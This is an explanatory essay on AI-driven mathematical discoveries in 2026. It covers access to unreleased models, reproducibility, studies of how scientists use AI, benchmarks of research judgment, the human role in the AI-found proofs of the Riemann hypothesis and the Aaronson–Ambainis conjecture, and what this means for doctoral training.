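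For other discoveries, academics also lack access to the amount of computing used. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to settle the Navier–Stokes problem. A single agent would have to run for about 100 years to match that. Even the most expensive consumer subscription, which cost $500 a month according to AiSeek's *OpenAI combines Chat and Work limits for a small group* (2026), did not provide computing on that scale.

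### How far behind are the released models?

Released models are good enough for research. In its July announcement, OpenAI gave the example of three computer scientists, Barna Saha, Yinzhan Xu and Christopher Ye, who used GPT-5.5 Pro to help prove new limits on the speed of algorithms for high-dimensional geometry. They checked and refined the model's work themselves. The later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, up from 72.5% for GPT-5.5.

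By mid-November, a released model was helping with work close to one of October's three big results. OpenAI's research news page, *Science*, describes how GPT-6 Astra helped turn an idea for defining the Standard Model on a lattice, a grid of separate points, into a detailed proof. In October, an internal model had produced a proof about a completion of the Standard Model. The results differ, so the comparison is inexact, but it suggests that academics are months behind the companies, not years.

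A few months' delay in access can matter a great deal for famous open problems, because each can be solved for the first time only once. If a company tries its new model on thousands of them before anyone else has access, the best ones will already be solved when academics get this powerful tool. Academics can still ask new questions, and a well-chosen new question may be more valuable than an old one. But a young researcher who needs a recognised result soon would rather have had the chance to work on the old problems.

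OpenAI said on 6 October that it was working to release the model behind that day's papers, but gave no date. That model may not be the one that disproved ETH ten days later. If GPT-6.2 Astra is the product name for either model, OpenAI has largely kept its promise. Subscribers can't tell from the name whether it is, though OpenAI could easily clarify this. Voss, who covered both disproofs, identifies Anthropic's model only as Claude, and Anthropic's paper describes it only as an internal research version.

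### The case for wider access

The best argument for wider access is that it lets scientists choose the questions, and OpenAI has made that argument itself. In its July announcement, it wrote, "Our strategy is not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention". Outlook Business reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to "empower scientists" instead of having OpenAI work everything out alone. Ten weeks after the launch, OpenAI published results on 372 problems, having tried about 4,000 with a model that scientists could not use. This is hard to reconcile with its July statement because, although mathematicians had posed many of those problems, OpenAI decided which to attempt, when, and for how long.

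The advisory group AGMAI had asked companies to stop this practice, and a company could comply either by waiting or by sharing the model. Sharing would also connect each result to a person who worked on it. A complexity theorist who spends a week on a question with a model knows why the answer matters and has some reason to understand the proof, whereas someone has to recruit readers for a company's proof. Access alone wouldn't guarantee that understanding. If 200,000 academics used the same model without patience, they could produce far more unread papers than OpenAI has.

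Reproducibility matters more for the claims about the model than for the theorem. Anyone can confirm that ETH is false by running the Lean checker, without running Claude again. But Anthropic's statement that the model worked with "no human input" and OpenAI's success rate of 9% on the October problems are claims about experiments, so outsiders would have to repeat the runs to test them. They would want to know how many of ten attempts succeed, and whether the model still succeeds if nobody hints that the conjecture is false.

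Releasing the model later makes such a test harder, because the proofs have been public since late October and any model trained after that may have been trained on them. A fair repeat needs the October version, with no internet access. Companies could keep an unchanged copy of any model that makes a famous discovery and let outsiders test it, even if they never sell it.

The third argument is about independence. Academics on free seats rely on a company to renew them after a year, so they may hesitate to criticise it. They also share their unpublished ideas with it. OpenAI does not train models on the programme's data by default, which should reassure anyone who remembers Tristan Buckmaster's complaint in September, but it reserves the right to study how participants use ChatGPT. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) has already examined how 1,819 of them use it.

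Carly (2026), in *Revisiting Open Science in the Age of AI*, discusses open-weight models as a way for researchers to keep control. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so a university can run it on its own machines without sending data to an AI company. The university can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, which would let researchers repeat a run. Carly, who has worked in open science as an adviser and funder, wrote this six days before the news about ETH. Both disproofs came from models that the companies did not yet offer even to paying customers. This makes independence from the companies more attractive, but it also suggests that researchers who rely on open-weight models may have to do without the models that make the discoveries.

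### Why the companies hold back

Running a large model is expensive, and OpenAI does not have enough computing capacity to give its own subscribers unlimited use, so free accounts compete with paid ones for capacity. The Next Web's *OpenAI is giving 100,000 scientists free AI* argues that OpenAI could afford the July programme because it had cut the cost of running its models, partly by having a model improve its code. If so, academics will usually get a model once it has become cheap to run, by which time the company will have had time to try it on the best problems.

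Safety is a better reason to wait. Companies normally test a new model for dangerous abilities before selling it, and a model that can refute assumptions about hardness might also break codes. Anthropic's work on 3SUM had already undermined the assumption behind some cryptographic constructions. After that result, a company would be right to check carefully what else its model could do before giving it to millions of people.

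Neither reason rules out giving a few academics limited access. But Anthropic gave Alman and Vassilevska Williams only the public version of Claude, even though they were under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's AI for Science programme, launched in 2025, offered credits for its released models, mainly to researchers in biology.

In October 2025, Google gave five research institutions, including the Institute for Advanced Study, funding and access to AlphaEvolve, which searches for algorithms, and AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs. Neither was on general sale at the time. Few institutions were included, but the arrangement shows that a company can share a system with mathematicians before selling it.

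The companies have moved faster on funding the study of the results. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presented OpenAI's pledge as an answer to its critics. The money is part of a $15 million effort with Anthropic and the Simons Foundation to pay mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). The $15 million would come to about $40,000 for each of the 372 problems of 6 October, enough for several months of a young researcher's time. The funding doesn't let academics decide what the models work on.

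A company could let academics choose which problems its internal model works on without releasing the model. Academics would submit problems, and a committee that the company doesn't control would pick some. The company would run the model on those and check the answers for anything dangerous before passing them on. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each October result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost about the same, 1,000 problems would cost $100,000 to $1 million, which is at most 0.4% of the more than $250 million that OpenAI has committed to outside research through 2027. The company would also have to publish the failures, because a list of problems that its best model couldn't solve would help theorists decide what to assume next.

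## What will human experts still be needed for?

Many mathematicians expect to keep the job of choosing problems, which is what a committee that chose problems for a company's model would do. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue in *Mathematics of the Future* that AI won't make mathematicians obsolete. They expect the profession to give up its "ownership culture" of priority and publication records, and to value understanding, judgment, vision and communication instead.

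Others doubt that any of these will stay out of AI's reach. The mathematician Kit Yates thinks people will remember the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November as the moment when AI overtook them in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours" (Yates 2026, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). If he is right, AI may soon match experts' judgment too.

### Choosing questions

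People had asked all the famous questions that AI answered in the autumn of 2026. Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed ETH, Khot posed the unique games conjecture, and Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859. Even the 3SUM algorithm, which Claude found while working on something else, answered an old question. But this is weak evidence about whether models can ask good questions. A conjecture becomes famous because many people try to settle it and fail, so a question that a model asked last month could not be famous yet, however good it was.

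Records of how scientists use AI are more direct evidence. Liao and colleagues studied 1,819 academics in OpenAI's free-access programme. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), they analysed 580,186 scientific messages from 20 August to 22 September. About two thirds of the academics used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) breaks down the messages about ideas:

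| What the scientist did | Share of messages about ideas |
|---|---|
| Asked ChatGPT to refine an existing idea | 36% |
| Brought a specific question and asked for help with it | 35% |
| Asked ChatGPT to propose a question | 23% |
| Something else | 6% |

Scientists therefore supplied the question or idea about 70% of the time. Only 0.4% of scientific messages asked the AI to do a complete piece of research on its own. But Liao and colleagues also found that scientists often asked the AI what to investigate while they were still exploring directions, and mostly supplied their own question later, when they were developing something specific. If early suggestions shape the work that follows, the 23% figure understates ChatGPT's part in choosing what to study.

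OpenAI was studying its own product, and all three authors work for the company in some capacity. The participants had applied for more access to AI, so they were probably keener on it than most scientists. Because software sorted the messages to protect privacy, nobody could check its categories by hand. Liao acknowledges in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) that it is also unknown how many of the AI's ideas end up in published papers.

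The research-integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik told *Nature*, according to 许, that relying on AI for ideas could lead researchers to crowd into the same popular topics. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) gives some support to a related worry, that AI's ideas are less valuable. It compares AI-generated ideas with papers people wrote to follow up the same earlier work, and estimates each idea's likely impact from the citations of similar papers. The AI ideas scored 21% lower on average. Mathematics was the only one of 12 fields in which the difference was not statistically significant.

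That estimate is crude. For papers by people, its correlation with actual citations was only 0.155, so it can reveal a difference between two large groups but is nearly useless for judging a single idea. It therefore remains unclear whether AI asks worse mathematical questions than people do.

Scientists may also be changing their questions to suit the tools. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. According to a summary in Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), the main finding was that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, and less on the problems they call hardest. If researchers drift towards problems a model can help with, they will still choose the questions, but from a narrower range.

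People will still make some of the choices about which questions to research, because those choices depend partly on what we want to know. A model can be better than we are at algebra, but it can't be a better judge of our preferences in quite the same way. Predicting which questions will prove fruitful, however, is a skill that a model could learn.

### Time saved and time spent checking

Google's study suggests that choosing among ideas is becoming more important. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with an inventory of 2,600 specialised AI models and about 15 million interactions with Gemini, Google's general-purpose AI. The interactions covered all kinds of tasks, so the team used software to pick out the scientific work. Like OpenAI, Google was studying its own product, and 15 of the 18 authors list an affiliation with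 Google or Google DeepMind.

The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of that time back into research. They also reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, that they spent a lot of time verifying what AI produced, and that they were shifting towards safer questions. Mathematicians don't need a laboratory to test a hypothesis, but they have a similar backlog of proofs that nobody has read.

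OpenAI's participants estimated that the same work would have taken 1.9 times as long without AI. Over a 40-hour week, that would mean saving 36 hours, five times Google's figure. The two estimates are compatible if scientists spend only about eight hours a week on tasks that AI speeds up this much.

Neither company timed anyone, and people can badly misjudge their own speed. *LLMs and the work of science* (Bresnahan, 2026) describes a randomised study in which 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on familiar tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster. In three other experiments with 4,867 programmers, AI increased the number of completed tasks by 26%. All four studies tested earlier tools, so they don't show how much time a scientist saves now, but they are a good reason not to take the seven-hour figure literally.

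The evidence on checking is more believable, because participants who like AI have less reason to exaggerate its faults. About 45% of respondents to OpenAI's survey said having to check or correct answers limited ChatGPT's value. In the message records, scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise. The records don't include anything they checked on paper or with a colleague.

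### Judging importance

Researchers with more ideas than they can pursue have to decide which ones matter. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI can do this in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then met two at a time to discuss their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the scores that the researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs. AI models then had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers had preferred.

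The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, or about 55. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would have agreed on 77%, or about 71. Random guessing would match about 46. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, and nearly all the models' scores were statistically hard to tell from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

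GPT-5.6 Sol also does very well on research-level mathematics, so mathematical skill doesn't seem to be enough for this kind of judgment. But the human score looks less impressive given how the pairs were selected. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. People therefore agree on which proposals are better mainly when the gap is large and they have talked it over. The labels also record only which proposals researchers preferred, so they don't show which would have worked.

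A reader commenting on *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought the model did not have enough time or information either. The model agreed with the researchers more often, 69% of the time, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If those were among the 92, it agreed with them on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that this is because models pay too much attention to how well a proposal answers its prompt. This sounds like a fault that a company could correct.

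Two other tests had similar results. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts compared research proposals written by AI, and an AI judge, Mistral Large, agreed with their votes on overall quality 63% of the time. Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, found that AI judges consistently rated AI-written research questions as highly novel, but human experts disagreed. Many of the questions were narrow or stayed close to the paper that prompted them, and the judges often overlooked this unless told to look for it. A company that let a model choose among its own questions could therefore end up with thousands of small variations on existing work, each rated as highly novel.

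Scientists are handing some of this judgment to AI anyway. More than a quarter of those in OpenAI's study had used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, according to 许, although many journals restrict or forbid its use in peer review.

### Guiding a proof

Two proofs from November show that the human contribution to finding a proof can vary widely. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge guided an unreleased Claude model towards a proof through what Häggström calls "judicious and patient prompting" (*Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, 2026). Alpöge himself said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

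If that is accurate, an expert was useful for choosing the approach and became less useful as the work went on. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, but he claimed less credit for himself than he might have, so there is no obvious reason to doubt him. We can't tell from his account whether Claude needed him at all, because nobody has reported giving the same model the same problem without a number theorist to steer it.

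The proof left people with a great deal to do. Alpöge released only the Lean file, which was 17 million lines long. He said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore reports that he later admitted this was a joke and the real figure was about 60,000. He bet that most of it was unnecessary. A version in 76,000 lines of Lean, less than half a percent of the original length, was online by 25 November. Even so, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

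The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, has a shorter history and went differently. It concerns polynomials whose variables are each 0 or 1 and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives the example

$$f = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3.$$

A variable's influence is the square of the change in f when that variable is flipped, averaged over all inputs. Flipping $x_4$ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of $x_3$ is 0.01, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have an influence of 0.02, since each affects f only when the other is 1. The conjecture is that, however many variables there are, some variable has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, where v is the variance of f and d is its degree.

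Aaronson and Ambainis cared about this because of quantum computers. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of this kind with degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can simulate it by reading the most influential bit, putting the value into the polynomial and repeating until the result hardly varies. If there is always an influential bit to read, this works quickly for most inputs, so a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer readings than an ordinary one.

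A research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), using an internal Anthropic model, found a complete proof on the third day of a run. PSI's account mentions no mathematician steering the run. People had posed the question, built the system and published the ideas that the proof extends, including some by Shachar Lovett and Jiapeng Zhang. Aaronson says he doesn't know how much PSI's own software added to what the model could do.

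Experts understood this proof within weeks. Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan had settled an important special case in August, and PSI asked them to comment before the announcement. They found that the argument brought several lines of research together "in a rather magical way", and by 8 November they had written an exposition. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) recommends this exposition as a starting point. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof himself, and says he is no longer an expert on his own conjecture.

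| | Riemann hypothesis | Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Human part in the search | A number theorist guided the approach | PSI built and ran the system |
| What came out first | 17 million lines of Lean, no paper | A Lean proof and a paper |
| Human understanding | Nobody could explain it in late November | Four specialists had written an exposition by 8 November |

People understood the proof sooner in the case with less human guidance, probably more because of the length of the proofs than because of how the models found them. It also helped that four people had recently worked on nearly the same problem. PSI's system overtook them within months, but what they had learned in August enabled them to read its proof.

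Human experts were also needed to explain the theorem's consequences. Aaronson reports that the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. The theorem rules out one kind of speed-up that most researchers already thought impossible, and it doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers. A good model could probably have explained this as well as Aaronson did, but many readers are more likely to believe someone whose name is on the conjecture.

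### Will AI take over judgment too?

In *A beginning for mathematics* (2026), Daniel Litt assumes that AI will soon be far better than people at most or all of mathematics. He argues that human understanding can still deepen, even as the production of interesting mathematics depends on it less. This position is stronger than a list of tasks that machines can't do, because a better model wouldn't refute it. But Litt also thinks that unless academic mathematics adapts, its institutions could plausibly let human understanding stall.

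In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede try to protect the human role by defining a proof as something that people can share and understand, and that gives them insight. By that definition, the Lean file for the Riemann hypothesis isn't yet a proof. The definition reasonably explains why mathematicians want more than a certificate. But a model that writes a clear explanation would satisfy it, so the definition doesn't reserve any of the work for people.

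The main reason to think AI will take over judgment too is how fast it has improved at everything else. Litt points out that three years earlier these systems couldn't reliably add two numbers. Judgment has plausibly lagged behind because good training examples are scarce. A company can train a model on millions of attempted proofs because a computer can mark each one right or wrong. Nobody can mark research questions that way, and Baig and colleagues needed several experts and a round of discussions to produce 92 usable comparisons. Companies are used to overcoming such shortages, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

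More examples of expert judgment may not help a model much if the experts disagree. When good researchers rank the same proposals differently, there may be no single right ranking to learn. A field can benefit from that disagreement, because people who back different ideas explore more of them. A thousand copies of one model would probably favor the same ideas. So there is a case for keeping many human judges even if the best model becomes better than any of them.

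### How would students learn judgment?

Mathematicians develop judgment slowly, usually by getting stuck. A doctoral student spends years on an unsolved problem, tries ideas that fail, and learns to recognise a hopeless approach early. If a model can solve the same problem in an afternoon, it is hard to see why the student should spend years on it, or how they could prove that they had done the work themselves.

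A student can still practise on a problem that a model has solved, as long as they don't look at the answer. An adviser who has seen the solution could even give better hints, and would know that the problem can be solved, which advisers have often had to guess. But the student would no longer earn a first result that impresses a hiring committee, and would need the self-control to stay stuck for months when they could ask a model for the answer.

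Etingof and Gerovitch focus on how people can prove their ability. They propose that graduate programmes and hiring committees rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and collaborative work, and stop treating papers alone as decisive. They also outline research labs where groups think together, use AI carefully and check what it produces. TASTE lends this some support. Agreement between researchers rose from 53% to 68% after they talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues excluded the less confident ratings. Excluding those ratings must account for some of the rise, but the researchers also discovered in conversation that they had misread a proposal or underrated an objection. A student who has to defend an opinion aloud gets the same kind of correction.

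In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Terence Tao argued that mathematicians should put less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on digesting proofs, including finding a result's "right proof rather than its first proof". Bresnahan, who writes about biology, similarly wants universities to reward mentoring and replication, and journals to pay their reviewers. Students could do a lot of this work, and it would teach them judgment, because finding the right proof means deciding which parts of a long argument matter.

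Departments had started discussing this before the October releases. Twenty-four mathematicians met at Harvard on 17 and 18 September to draw up recommendations for doctoral programmes. CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) offers these recommendations as a starting point for each department.

Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut had received several messages from students who no longer knew whether to pursue a career in mathematics. His advice in *What should we tell our students?* (2026) was "Keep calm and carry on studying math." Two weeks later, in a reply on the blog Proofs and Prompts (2026), he urged professors with permanent jobs to read an anonymous doctoral student's essay, *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?*, because many students think the same way.

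In Proofs and Prompts' *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), Thomas Koberda and Alex Kontorovich discuss jobs in a world where AI surpasses people at essentially every technical task. Kontorovich argues that people will still be paid to do mathematics, and that universities will therefore want to hire more people who know it. In *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), Tarik Aougab of Haverford College writes that whatever the goals of mathematics are, people can't achieve them without ample opportunity to study it. He mocks the alternative, in which society divides its money among people, models and planks of wood according to how much mathematical truth each produces.

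Some universities are already reducing that opportunity. In November, Dartmouth College cancelled admissions to its mathematics doctorate for 2027–28, a month before the deadline, and said it would not read the applications it had received. The programme normally takes seven to nine students a year. According to 封面新闻's *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* (2026), Dartmouth's official reason was a departmental review with no end date. A professor there, speaking anonymously, mainly blamed falling federal support for theoretical research and the administration's new priorities, but also thought that AI was undermining a model of training in which students pose problems and prove results on their own.

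Money seems the better explanation. D'Agostino (2026) notes in *It Is a Small Math Program* that the college is trying to cut $50 million in spending. The professor estimated that one doctorate costs at least $500,000 over five years, so skipping a year's intake would save roughly $4 million. Fifty-five American research universities had admitted 15% fewer doctoral students across all subjects for autumn 2026 before most of the year's big AI proofs. George Washington University paused its mathematics doctorate for a year, citing financial reasons, and plans to offer funded places again in 2027.

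AI still makes such programmes easier to cut, because an administrator can ask why the students are needed. D'Agostino, who earned her own doctorate at Dartmouth, responds that mathematics needs more programmes like Dartmouth's, which also train people to understand, teach and communicate the subject. A student who would have started there in 2027 might have finished in 2032. If a model proves something important that year, the people best prepared to read the proof will be those who spent the previous five years struggling with the same problem.
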